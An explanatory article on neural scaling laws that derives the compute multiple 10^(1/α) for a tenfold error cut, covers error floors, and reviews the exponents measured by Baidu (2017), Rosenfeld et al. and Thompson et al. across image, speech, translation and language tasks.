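# Measured error exponents and the compute needed to cut error tenfold

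## How an exponent becomes a compute multiple

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate an AI model's error to the resources used to train it. To find one, researchers train a series of models with increasing amounts of data and computation, then plot each model's error against the amount used. Over wide ranges, the points tend to follow a power law, a curve on which every tenfold increase in the resource removes the same fraction of the remaining error. The exponent measures how steeply the curve falls, and it can be used to calculate how much more data or computation would cut the error tenfold. Depending on the exponent, the multiple may be 10 or 10²⁰. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), at the Chinese company Baidu, found in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* that exponents differ from field to field.

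*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats scaling laws, which are not laws in the physicist's sense, as regularities within one controlled family of experiments, useful as long as the model design, data mix and evaluation method stay comparable from run to run.

### Data, parameters, compute and error

The models are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "cat". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a training algorithm runs the model on many examples and adjusts the parameters when the model makes mistakes. Depending on the field, these examples, called the training data, are labelled photographs, hours of transcribed speech, sentences paired with their translations, or plain text. Developers count such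 text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. Engineers also use "compute" to mean chips or their speed, but scaling laws use the total number of operations.

For language models there is a simple rule of thumb. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes about 2 FLOP per parameter. A second pass then runs backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost of the first, so 4 more. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) adds these up to an overall factor of 6, and with N parameters and D tokens the training compute C is

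C ≈ 6·N·D.

*UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to published models. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The studies measure error in two ways that look alike on a graph. One is the error rate, the share of answers, words or characters that the model gets wrong. It runs from 0 to 100%, and it is what a user notices. People often count reliability in nines. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Each further nine is a tenfold cut in the error rate, and the term can also describe any tenfold cut, such as from 20% to 2%.

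Cross-entropy loss is the other measure, and the usual one for language models. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is 0 when p is 1, and 2.3 when p is one in ten. Blind guessing among 1,000 possible labels for an image gives a loss of about 6.9, which Hestness and colleagues use as the mark of a model that has learned nothing.

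Loss depends on the probability a model gives the correct answer, so cutting it tenfold is not the same as making a tenth as many errors. Two image classifiers that always rank the correct label first both have an error rate of zero, but if one gives that label a probability of 51% and the other 99%, their losses are 0.67 and 0.01. When a language model's loss falls tenfold, from 2.3 to 0.23, the typical probability it gives the right word rises from 10% to 79%. This is a large improvement, but it is not equivalent to going from 90% reliability to 99%.

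### From exponent to multiple

Write E for the error, X for the resource (data, parameters or compute) and α for the exponent. A power law is the relation

E = A·X^(−α).

Lowering the constant factor A moves the whole curve down without making it steeper. Taking logarithms gives log E = log A − α·log X, a straight line with slope −α, which is why scaling plots nearly always have logarithmic axes.

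Now suppose a developer has error E₁ at compute X₁ and wants a tenth of that error. Call the compute this would take X₂. Both points lie on the curve:

E₁ = A·X₁^(−α)

E₁/10 = A·X₂^(−α)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes the constant and the starting error together, and leaves 10 = (X₂/X₁)^α. Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives the compute multiple:

X₂/X₁ = 10^(1/α).

The same calculation works for any reduction in error. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the compute multiple for halving the error as 2^(1/α). The table lists the multiples for halving and for a tenfold cut, along with how much the error falls when compute increases tenfold.

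| Exponent α | Fall in error from 10 times more compute | Multiple to halve the error | Multiple for one nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | about 1 million | 10^20 |
| 0.1 | 21% | about 1,000 | 10^10 |
| 0.2 | 37% | 32 | 10^5 |
| 0.3 | 50% | about 10 | about 2,150 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 4 | 100 |
| 1 | 90% | 2 | 10 |

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) makes small exponents easier to picture by inverting them. With an exponent of 0.05, error falls as the twentieth root of compute, so the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of the improvement. Halving the error therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The essay's 0.05 comes from a curve of cross-entropy loss, so a millionfold increase in compute halves the loss but does not necessarily halve the share of wrong answers.

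Because the starting error cancels, every tenfold cut in error multiplies compute by the same factor, 10^(1/α). Cutting error from 10% to 1% requires that multiple, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% requires it again. These multiples compound, so total compute grows exponentially with the number of tenfold cuts. Three cuts at α = 0.3 multiply compute by 10^10, the same as one cut at α = 0.1.

A hypothetical model that took as much compute as Qwen3-8B, is right 90% of the time at some task, and improves with α = 0.3 would need about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP to reach 99%, 8 × 10^30 to reach 99.9%, and 1.7 × 10^34 to reach 99.99%. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, cites a 2023 estimate by Barnett that all the AI hardware in the world could perform at most 3 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. On that hardware, reaching 99% would take days, 99.9% about a quarter of a century, and 99.99% more than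 50,000 years. The stock of chips has grown since 2023, but even with a thousand times as much hardware, reaching 99.99% would still take more than 50 years.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that reliability is a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". This can be true even if each nine multiplies the resources needed by a constant factor, provided that resources grow exponentially. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training compute has risen about fourfold a year. At that pace, each nine would take five and a half years if it required 2,150 times as much compute, and nearly 17 years if it required ten billion times as much. The time per nine stays constant only while that growth lasts. Karpathy was also talking about engineering as a whole,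 including finding and fixing individual failures, which a scaling law doesn't cover.

Algorithmic improvements have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year, according to the same Epoch estimates. This lowers the constant but, as Forethought stresses, doesn't change the factor between one nine and the next. On a shallow curve, even a slight reduction in the constant has the same effect as a large increase in compute. With α = 0.1, a new method that cuts the error by 10% at every scale does as much as a 2.9-fold increase in compute.

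### How small errors in α grow

The compute multiple is 10^(1/α), so a small uncertainty in α can become a huge one in the multiple. If α is 0.05 ± 0.005, the multiple ranges from about 10^18 (at α = 0.055) to about 10^22 (at α = 0.045), so a 10% uncertainty in the exponent produces a ten-thousandfold range. The same ±0.005 around α = 0.3 hardly matters, because the multiple ranges only from about 1,900 to 2,450. An error of δ in α shifts the multiple by roughly δ/α² powers of ten, so multiples from shallow curves are much less reliable than those from steep ones.

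The statistical fit for these exponents can be very tight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports 95% confidence intervals of at most ±0.001 for the exponents of its language models. At α = 0.05, even ±0.001 leaves a sixfold range in the compute multiple. The paper attributes larger uncertainties to the tuning of training settings, the choice of data set, and the assumed floor (the loss that would remain with unlimited resources), none of which the confidence intervals reflect.

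In an experiment that varies the resource by a factor of a thousand, an exponent of 0.1 only halves the error. On a logarithmic scale, that is three-tenths of a tenfold cut, and the remaining seven-tenths is extrapolation. Zhao and Ren show that, if the curve keeps its shape, uncertainty in the exponent widens the forecast steadily with the logarithmic distance from the measured runs. If the curve bends, the forecast can be wrong by more than any error bar indicates.

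### From data to compute

Some studies, including Baidu's, measured error against the amount of data. Their exponents give the multiple of data needed to cut error tenfold. The compute multiple is larger, because a developer who collects more data normally trains a bigger model to make use of it.

Suppose the best number of parameters grows as a power p of the amount of data, N ∝ D^p, and suppose the number of passes the training makes over the data stays the same. The compute for each example is proportional to N, and the number of examples is D. Total compute therefore grows as

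C ∝ N·D ∝ D^(1+p).

Solving this for D gives D ∝ C^(1/(1+p)). Substituting that into the data law E ∝ D^(−α_D), where α_D is the data exponent, gives E ∝ C^(−α_D/(1+p)). The compute exponent is therefore the data exponent divided by 1+p, and the compute multiple is the data multiple raised to the power 1+p. With a data exponent of 0.3 and p = 0.6, cutting error tenfold takes about 2,150 times more data and 215,000 times more compute.

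Some direct evidence supports the assumption that compute per example is proportional to the number of parameters. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, counted operations while training networks for images, speech, translation and text, and found a linear relation in every case once a model had more than 30 to 100 million parameters. Compute per parameter varied from 149 FLOP for each training example in translation to 1,111 in image recognition, but this changes only the constant of proportionality, which cancels out of the compute multiple.

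They also give reasons why p should lie between 0.5 and 1. If a model had to grow faster than its data, one could store the data instead of training a model. Theoretical results on network capacity suggest that model size must grow at least as the square root of the data. The compute multiple is then between the data multiple to the power 1.5 and the data multiple squared. They project that cutting translation errors from 28% to 12% of word pieces would require 750 times more data and a model 90 times larger, which together mean 67,500 times more compute for considerably less than a tenfold cut in error. For images, cutting the error rate from 19.4% to 5% would require 81 times more data and 12 times more parameters, or a little under a thousand times the compute.

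The same conversion applies when a developer divides a compute budget as well as possible between a bigger model and more data. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, starts from a loss with one term that shrinks as N^(−a) and another that shrinks as D^(−b). The best division makes N grow as D^(b/a), so p is b/a and the compute exponent is ab/(a+b). In Zhao's example, a = 1/2 and b = 1/4, so the compute exponent is 1/6. Cutting both terms tenfold then takes a million times more compute, with 100 times more parameters and 10,000 times more data.

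This calculation assumes a fixed number of passes over the data. Compute grows more slowly than D^(1+p) if larger data sets need fewer passes, and faster for the same reduction in error if the developer has run out of fresh data and repeats old data.

### When some of the error cannot go away

So far the error could fall towards zero. In practice some of it may be out of reach. Hestness and colleagues list two reasons: the input may not contain enough information to determine the right answer, and some of the labels in the data may simply be wrong. Language-model loss has a floor of the same kind, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. With a floor F the law becomes

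E = F + A·X^(−α),

and only the part above the floor, E − F, follows the power law. For a loss, researchers call this part the reducible loss.

To cut the total error tenfold, a developer has to bring the part above the floor down from E − F to E/10 − F. Dividing the two as before gives

compute multiple = ((E − F)/(E/10 − F))^(1/α).

When F = 0, the multiple is again 10^(1/α). As F approaches a tenth of the current error, the denominator goes to zero and the multiple to infinity. Lu derives the same steep rise for any target loss close to the floor.

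If a system has an error rate of 10%, a floor of 0.5% and α = 0.3, cutting its error to 1% means reducing the part above the floor from 9.5 percentage points to 0.5. That nineteenfold cut takes 19^(1/0.3), or about 18,000, times as much compute, compared with 2,150 times without the floor. A developer who relied on the simple formula and used 2,150 times as much compute would end at 1.45% instead of 1%. A lower floor of 0.1% raises the multiple only to about 3,000, while a floor of 0.9% raises it to 3.4 million, and with a floor of 1% no amount of compute is enough. The rule that each additional nine of accuracy takes the same multiple of compute also fails when there is a floor, since a system with a 0.5% floor can get from 10% error to 1% but can never reach 0.1%.

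A floor is easy to miss in the data because, well above it, the curve still looks like a straight line on logarithmic axes, though slightly too shallow. The local slope, meaning the slope that total error appears to follow at a given point, is α·(E − F)/E. In the example, it is 0.285 when the error is 10%, and few experiments could detect the difference from the true 0.3. It falls to 0.15 when the error reaches 1%. Someone who measured 0.285 and assumed no floor would forecast a multiple of about 3,200, less than a fifth of the real one.

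Fitting a floor along with the exponent is the obvious remedy, but a curve that levels off slightly can mean either a high floor with a steep approach or a low floor with a shallow one. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), fits to the same language-model runs gave an exponent of about 0.048 with the floor held low and about 0.074 with the floor free to rise. With those exponents, cutting reducible loss tenfold takes 7 × 10^20 and 3 × 10^13 times more compute, respectively. The two figures differ by a factor of about twenty million, though they do not describe quite the same target, because each fit measures reducible loss from a different floor.

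## Baidu's 2017 study of four fields

Before 2017, researchers had plotted error against training data for single applications, and theorists had worked out that the exponent should usually be 0.5 or 1. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu applied one procedure to machine translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They found a power law in all four fields, but nearly all the exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35. With an exponent of 0.5, cutting error tenfold takes 100 times as much data. With the exponents Baidu measured, the same cut takes about 1,700 times as much data for image recognition and about 2 × 10^15 times as much for word-level language modelling.

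### How the team measured a learning curve

A learning curve plots a model's error on new examples against the number of examples it trained on. In each field, the team chose a large data set and a network design that had recently produced the best published results. They shuffled the data and took subsets of it, each about twice the size of the last, until the largest held a hundred to a thousand times as many examples as the smallest. They scored every model on a validation set that shared no examples with the subsets.

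The team searched for the best model size for each subset, because a small network runs out of capacity as the data grows, and using one size throughout would have given a misleading curve. On the smallest subset, they trained many reduced versions of the network, with fewer or narrower layers, and kept the one with the lowest validation error. For each larger subset, they estimated how much bigger the network should be, trained a range of candidates around that size, and again kept the best. In most cases they also varied training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step.

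The Baidu team removed most regularisation, meaning techniques that limit how much a network memorises its training examples. Regularisation reduces a network's effective capacity, so with it they could not have told how large a model each subset needed. The published translation runs were an exception and kept dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but runs without it gave similar exponents. The experiments took about 50 years of graphics processor (GPU) time in total, and the longest single run took six weeks.

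The published curves plot the error of the best model at each data size. The horizontal axis shows only data, but the models also get larger as the data increases, so a developer who adds data without enlarging the model should not expect the same improvement.

### Guessing, power law, floor

Hestness and colleagues divide a complete learning curve into three regions. In the first, the model has too little data to do better than guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the error rate stayed near 99.9%, the rate for random guessing, until the networks had seen roughly 25 photographs per category. The second is the power-law region, and in the third the curve flattens out at a minimum error.

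The multiple 10^(1/α) applies only in the power-law region. The team saw error floors in toy problems but never reached one in a real application, and they fitted their main curves without a floor.

At the large-data end of several curves, however, the measured errors drifted above the straight line. An approaching floor on the error could also cause this drift, but the team blamed the training settings, because large networks are harder to train well on large data sets. For word prediction, a further search for better settings brought the errors back to the line or just above it, which is decent evidence for their explanation. But the team searched harder because points were off the line, and had no such reason to search when points were already on it, so the procedure itself favours straight lines.

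### The exponents

The table lists each exponent, measured using the best model at each data size, and how many times more data a tenfold cut in error would require if error had no floor.

| Task and data set | Network | Measure of error | Data exponent | Data multiple for one nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ImageNet | ResNet | top-5 error rate | 0.488 | 110 |
| Images, ImageNet | ResNet | cross-entropy loss | 0.35 | 720 |
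| Images, ImageNet | ResNet | top-1 error rate | 0.309 | 1,700 |
| Speech, 11,940 hours of recordings | Deep Speech 2 and an attention model | wrong characters | 0.299 | 2,200 |
| German to English, WMT'16 | LSTM with attention | wrong word pieces | 0.128 | 6 × 10^7 |
| Next character, Billion Word | recurrent highway network, Adam | cross-entropy loss | 0.0954 | 3 × 10^10 |
| Next character, Billion Word | recurrent highway network, SGD | cross-entropy loss | 0.0936 | 5 × 10^10 |
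| Next word, Billion Word | LSTM and recurrent highway network | cross-entropy loss | 0.0656 | 2 × 10^15 |

ResNets are image networks with shortcut connections that let a signal skip layers. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks process a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of earlier items. Attention lets a network draw on the most relevant earlier items. SGD and Adam are optimizers, which adjust the parameters during training.

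For images and speech, cutting error tenfold would take a large but still imaginable amount of data. In their 2019 follow-up, Hestness and colleagues give the full ImageNet curve as E = 15.0·D^(−0.309), where E is the error rate and D is the number of photographs. With 1.3 million photographs, the formula gives an error rate of 19.4%, which matches the best result they listed at the time. Cutting that to 1.94% would take about 2.2 billion labelled photographs. In speech, a tenfold cut from the error reached with the full set of recordings would take roughly 26 million hours of transcribed audio, or about 3,000 years of continuous speech.

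Translation needs far more data. The training set had 4.5 million sentence pairs, with about 130 million word pieces in each language. Multiplying 130 million by 6 × 10^7 gives around 8 × 10^15 word pieces per language. That is more than 200 times the amount of text used to train Qwen3-8B, and all of it would have to come with translations.

In translation, the team also tested networks of fixed size, the setup theorists usually assume. They trained one network of 17 million parameters and another of 48 million on every subset of the data, and fitted each curve with a power law plus a constant. The constant is the error level at which the network runs out of capacity. The exponents were 0.36 for the smaller network and 0.30 for the larger, and the fits were accurate to within 0.6%. These exponents describe only the error above each network's plateau, so they can be more than twice as steep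 as the 0.128 that describes total error when the best model is used for each amount of data. Cutting the error above the plateau tenfold would take about 600 times as much data for the smaller network and 2,150 times as much for the larger, but total error would fall by less because the plateau stays the same.

For word prediction, the multiple of 2 × 10^15 is for a tenfold cut in loss that is almost certainly out of reach. In 2019, Hestness and colleagues gave the best loss at the time as 3.37 per word and chose 2.48 as a goal because it was near published estimates of the lower bound for English text. A tenfold cut would bring the loss to 0.337, far below those estimates. By their projection, even the 26% cut from 3.37 to 2.48 would need 100 times more text and a network 23 times larger, or 2,300 times more compute. The exponent of 0.0656 is therefore best read as a local slope of total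 loss. It does not separate the floor from the reducible part, and it cannot show how fast either the reducible loss or the share of wrong words would fall.

### Three exponents from the same photographs

The three ImageNet exponents come from the same networks and images. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network doesn't rank the right label first, and top-5 error is the share for which the right label isn't among its five best guesses. Every image that counts toward top-5 error also counts toward top-1 error, but the two rates can fall at different speeds.

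Dividing the top-5 power law by the top-1 power law gives the share of top-1 errors that are also top-5 errors. This share shrinks as D^(−0.179), or by about a third for every tenfold increase in data. So as the data grows, a growing share of the remaining top-1 errors are near misses, as when the network ranks a similar dog breed first and the right breed second. Top-1 error falls more slowly than top-5 error because it includes these near misses.

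Unlike error rate, cross-entropy loss also falls when a network grows more confident about photographs it already labels correctly. Hestness and colleagues warn that the exponents for loss and error rate are not directly comparable because the two measures have different ranges.

Cutting error tenfold on ImageNet can take 110, 720 or 1,700 times more data, depending on how error is measured. For language models, the team reported only the loss, so there is no exponent for the share of words or characters predicted wrongly.

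### Why theory had predicted 0.5 or 1

Averaging out chance gives an exponent of 0.5. In an appendix, Hestness and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which a program counts heads to estimate how often a fair coin lands heads. After n flips, its estimate is off by about 0.4/√n on average. That is 4 percentage points after 100 flips and 0.4 points after 10,000, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many flips.

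Learning is faster when the examples contain no noise and the model can represent a perfect rule. Suppose the task is to find the cut-off on a line above which every point has the label "high". After n random examples, the cut-off must lie between the highest "low" point and the lowest "high" one, and that gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The exponent is therefore 1, and ten times more data cuts error tenfold. More generally, according to Novikov (2026) in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, the classical upper bound on error for a class of models with fixed complexity falls as D^(−1/2), or roughly as D^(−1) if the class contains a rule that makes no mistakes. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes an approximate analysis in which the exponent is 2 when a whole range of parameter settings, rather than a single one, gives perfect answers.

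Real tasks break these assumptions. Nobody knows whether any setting of a translation network represents a perfect rule, and Baidu's models grew with the data instead of keeping a fixed complexity. Baidu ran the fixed-size translation models to get as close to the theory as was practical. Their exponents of 0.30 and 0.36 closed much, but not all, of the gap between 0.128 and 0.5.

The classical bounds also hold for the worst possible distribution of data, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* stresses that the curve for one actual distribution may have quite a different shape. In Novikov's model, for example, a learner masters a situation once it has encountered it, and a long tail of rare situations is enough to push the exponent well below 0.5. A related toy model in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) gives an exponent of 1 when rarer items become exponentially less frequent. Most experiments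 show much smaller exponents, which suggests that real data has a heavier tail.

### Converting the data exponents to compute

Hestness and colleagues published data exponents but no compute exponents. They also measured how the size of the best model grows with the data, N ∝ D^p, and dividing a data exponent by 1 + p gives the compute exponent, as the previous section explained. For ImageNet they found p = 0.573, so the top-1 compute exponent is 0.309/1.573, or about 0.20. Cutting top-1 error tenfold then takes 1,700 times more photographs and a network about 70 times larger, which multiply to about 120,000 times more compute.

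The remaining conversions work the same way. All the compute figures in the table are calculations from Baidu's exponents, not measurements.

| Task and measure | Growth of model with data, p | Compute exponent | Compute multiple for one nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 0.573 | 0.31 | 1,700 |
| ImageNet, cross-entropy loss | 0.573 | 0.22 | 31,000 |
| ImageNet, top-1 error | 0.573 | 0.20 | 1.2 × 10^5 |
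| Speech, wrong characters | 0.54 | 0.19 | 1.4 × 10^5 |
| Translation, wrong word pieces | 0.68 | 0.076 | 10^13 |
| Next character, SGD, loss | 0.78 | 0.053 | 10^19 |
| Next character, Adam, loss | 0.92 | 0.050 | 10^20 |
| Next word, two-layer LSTM, loss | 0.69 | 0.039 | 6 × 10^25 |

The values of p for speech and translation come from the 2019 follow-up by Hestness and colleagues and are less reliable than the others. In 2017 the team had tried too few sizes of speech network to learn much about how size grows with data. For translation, they described changing the number of parameters roughly in proportion to the data, which would make p about 1 and the multiple 4 × 10^15 instead of 10^13.

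The conversion assumes that compute per example is proportional to the number of parameters, that the number of passes over the data is constant, and that there is no floor on the error. Most of the image networks, which ranged from 89,000 to 121 million parameters, were too small for the proportionality to hold well. For word models, the team gives p an uncertainty of 5%, which alone is enough to raise or lower the compute multiple by a factor of more than three. The compute figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and those for the language tasks are barely accurate even to that level.

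Still, the fields differ by far more than these uncertainties. The estimates are near 10^5 or lower for images and speech, and 10^13 or higher for translation and language modelling. An exponent of 0.1 gives 10^10, which fits none of the four fields.

### Better designs lowered the constant

The study's most quoted finding is that changing the model architecture or optimizer barely changed the exponent. On word prediction, LSTMs with two layers, LSTMs with four layers and recurrent highway networks gave almost parallel learning curves. The deeper LSTM was about 1.5% less accurate than the shallower one throughout. On character prediction, switching from SGD to Adam lowered the loss by about 5% at every data size, the same improvement as training with SGD on about 70% more text. Deep Speech 2 and the attention model had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296, even though they work on different principles.

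Hestness and colleagues concluded from this that better model designs and optimizers lower the constant, while the task probably sets the exponent. They argued that to steepen the curve, a model would have to learn more from each additional example as the data set grows, and they suspected that this would require changes to the data, such as filtering it. Later work has tested whether exponents can change.

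The conclusion is worded more broadly than the evidence supports. For images, the team tested only ResNets of varying depth and width, and for translation they used a single design, so the claim about architectures rests on word prediction and speech. The claim about optimizers rests mainly on character prediction. Every network they compared in those fields was recurrent.

Curves this shallow can be "almost parallel" and still imply very different data requirements. The paper's text gives the word-model exponent as 0.0656 to within 1%, but a summary table in its appendix lists 0.066 for LSTMs and 0.070 for recurrent highway networks. The difference would be hard to see on a plot, yet an exponent of 0.070 cuts the data multiple from 2 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^14.

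The finding concerns data exponents and doesn't fully carry over to compute. Adam's data exponent is slightly steeper than SGD's, but with Adam the best network was about 8 to 11 times larger and grew faster with the data. After conversion to compute, Adam's curve is shallower than SGD's, and its compute multiple is about ten times higher. The four-layer LSTM has the same data exponent as the two-layer one, but its p is 0.78 instead of 0.69, so its multiple is about 10^27 instead of 6 × 10^25. A design choice can therefore change how fast the required compute grows without changing the data exponent.

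### How much of a nine the experiments covered

None of these experiments came close to a tenfold cut. The power-law region for ImageNet ran from about 25 photographs per category to 800, a 32-fold range. At an exponent of 0.309, top-1 error falls by a factor of 2.9 over that range, which is slightly less than half of a tenfold cut on a logarithmic scale. The word models covered a 400-fold range, from 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word data set, but their loss fell by only a third because the curve is so shallow. That is about a sixth of a tenfold cut on the same scale, and the rest is extrapolated along a straight line over more than twelve further powers of ten in data.

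*The Shape of Learning Curves* also criticises the fitting. The Baidu team compared the power law with no other type of curve and did not analyse in general how well it fitted. The power law emerged only after they had tuned the model and its settings at each data size. The review concludes that a power law is no more than a good candidate. It also cites work that fitted error rates with a floor and found exponents of 0.3 and 0.7. These are steeper than most of Baidu's, as expected when the fit allows for a floor.

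The translation figure counts wrong word pieces rather than bad translations. Hestness and colleagues listed an error of 28% in 2019, so a tenfold improvement would leave 2.8% of the pieces wrong. English sentences in the test data averaged 25 word pieces, so if the errors occurred independently, about half of all sentences would still contain at least one. Some of those sentences would be good translations, since a word that differs from the reference text counts as an error even when it means the same thing.

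The networks are also old, and none of the tests used a transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers had introduced earlier in 2017. The word models trained on at most a few hundred million words, roughly a hundred thousand times less text than Qwen3-8B. We need the later studies to tell whether Baidu's language exponents still hold at that scale.

### Fitting data and model size together

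Baidu's method was expensive, since it required a new search for the best model at every data size, including the largest. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, did away with the search. They fixed a rule for making a network wider, left all the training settings alone, and trained every combination of several network sizes and several data sizes on six image collections and three collections of text. To each grid of results they fitted one formula,

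E = a·D^(−α) + b·N^(−β) + c,

where D is the amount of data, N the number of parameters and c sets the floor. They added a correction that keeps the error from rising above the level of random guessing. The formula makes it possible to see which resource is holding a model back: once the data term is much larger than the model term, a bigger network hardly helps.

The formula also extrapolated well to larger networks and datasets. In one ImageNet test, they fitted it only to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the photographs. Its predictions for all the larger combinations of network and dataset had an average relative deviation of 4.5%. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the average deviation was 0.5%.

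When the formula includes an error floor, the ImageNet exponents are much steeper than Baidu's, at 0.75 for data and 0.61 for parameters. Taken at face value, they mean that cutting the error above the floor tenfold requires about 22 times more photographs and 44 times more parameters. For the same number of passes over the data, that is about 940 times more compute, compared with 120,000 times more using Baidu's exponent. But the fitted floor is a little over 19%, so on this formula no amount of compute would bring top-1 error down to 10%, let alone 2%.

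The two studies trained similar networks on the same photographs, and each study's curve fits its own measurements well. Beyond the measured range, one curve keeps falling towards zero error, while the other levels off at 19%. That floor applies to a ResNet-50 trained with fixed settings, not to the task itself. Hestness and colleagues took 5% as a realistic goal in the same year, and image classifiers have since achieved error rates well below 19%.

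## Image recognition: published results pooled, and controlled experiments

Baidu's researchers got their ImageNet exponents by training their own networks, whereas Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues used published results in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They gathered 1,058 papers, recorded each model's error and computation where they could, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms. For ImageNet the slope was 0.11, so computation grows as roughly the 9th power of performance, defined as one divided by the error rate. On that line, halving the error takes about 500 times as much computation, and cutting it tenfold takes 10^9 times as much. The 95% confidence interval for the power runs from 7 to 13.9, so the multiple for a tenfold cut could be anywhere from 10^7 to nearly 10^14.

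### What the billion refers to

For this estimate, Thompson and colleagues counted the operations in a single pass through the network, because few papers reported training compute. Where a paper gave only the number of parameters, they estimated the operations from that. The factor of a billion would also apply to training compute if every network had trained on the same number of images, but larger networks often train on more.

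The 1,058 papers cover five fields, and the ImageNet fit uses 51 models. Computation explains only 43% of the variance in the logarithm of their error. A second fit followed the best 10% of models at each level of computation instead of the average, and gave a power of 11, which means that cutting error tenfold takes 10^11 times more computation per pass.

To get closer to training compute, the team also calculated a "hardware burden", the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time. This measures the most computation the processors could have done in that time, even if the training run used less. For ImageNet, the power was about 14, based on only 13 models. The slope was 0.07 with a standard error of 0.02, so going two standard errors either way gives a range of about 10^9 to 10^33 for the multiple needed to cut error tenfold.

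Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues revised *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* in 2022, using data from 1,527 papers. They measured compute as the total number of operations in training, including any pre-training on other data, instead of the compute for one pass. The ImageNet slope fell to 0.082, and computation explained 71% of the variance. The main text rounds the slope to 0.08 and gives the power as 12.5, but the regression table gives 12.1.

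The table shows the multiple for one nine in each version, with the number of data points behind it.

| Benchmark | Measure of computation | Multiple, 2020 | Multiple, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | one network pass | 10^9 (51) | not repeated |
| ImageNet | all training operations | not measured | 10^12 (80) |
| ImageNet | hardware burden | 10^14 (13) | 10^11 (104) |
| Question answering, SQuAD 1.1 | hardware burden | 5 × 10^7 (16) | 3 × 10^10 (12) |
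| Object detection, MS COCO | hardware burden | about 10^50 (33) | 10^16 (20) |
| Named-entity recognition, CoNLL 2003 | hardware burden | about 10^50 (13) | 10^37 (12) |

Object detection means finding each object in a picture, drawing a box around it and naming it. Named-entity recognition means tagging the people, places and organisations in a text. In both fields the 2020 slope was 0.02 after rounding, so the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025. Across that range, cutting error tenfold would take between 10^40 and 10^67 times as much compute, so a power of "around 50" shows little more than that the line was nearly flat. The 2022 estimate for object detection is 34 powers of ten lower than the 2020 one.

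For question answering, the power rose from 7.7 to 10.5, but the 2020 regression used the F1 score, while the 2022 one used the share of answers that exactly match a reference answer. Changing the definition of a mistake can change the exponent, as with top-1 and top-5 error in Baidu's study.

### What the lines imply for cost

In 2020 the best ImageNet error was 11.5%, at a training cost of around $1 million. Thompson and colleagues extended their hardware lines and projected that reaching 5% would take 10^5 times more computation and cost about $100 billion, and that reaching 1% would cost 10^20 dollars. In the revision, they started from 9% error, again at around $1 million, and projected that reaching 5% would take 567 times more computation and cost about $1 billion, and that reaching 1% would take 10^33 FLOP and cost 10^16 dollars. The projected price of 1% error had fallen ten-thousandfold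 in two years, mostly because the fitted power had dropped from about 14 to 10.8.

The choice of curve matters even more. Thompson and colleagues also tried a formula in which each tenfold increase in computation adds a fixed amount to performance instead of multiplying it. For the 13 ImageNet models of 2020, the two formulas fit about equally well, explaining 48% and 45% of the variance. With the alternative formula, reaching 1% error would cost 10^112 dollars. They offered the projections as a measure of how much more efficient the methods would have to become, not as sums they expected anyone to pay.

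### Why a slope across papers is not an exponent

Researchers running a controlled experiment decide what changes along with compute, but models from different published papers often differ in many ways at once. A model from 2020 typically used more compute than one from 2012, but it also had a better design, better training methods and often more data. A line fitted through both models reflects the effect of all these changes, so treating it as the effect of compute alone makes the slope too steep and the estimated increase in compute needed to cut error tenfold too small.

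The team checked for this by adding the year of publication to the regression. In the 2020 version, the slope stayed at 0.11, and three years of progress in methods reduced error as much as ten times more computation did. The revision found the same equivalence, but the slope fell from 0.082 to 0.065, which raised the increase in computation needed to cut error tenfold from a factor of about 10^12 to 3 × 10^15. With computation held constant, error falls by 9% a year in the first version's fit and 5% in the second's, so better methods alone would take 25 or 45 years to cut error tenfold. However, the calendar year is a crude proxy for better methods, and Thompson and colleagues note that new methods may need more computation.

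Random errors in the recorded computation have the opposite effect. They flatten the fitted line, which makes the estimated compute multiple too large. Selection also matters, because the analysis could include only papers that disclosed their computation, and most did not.

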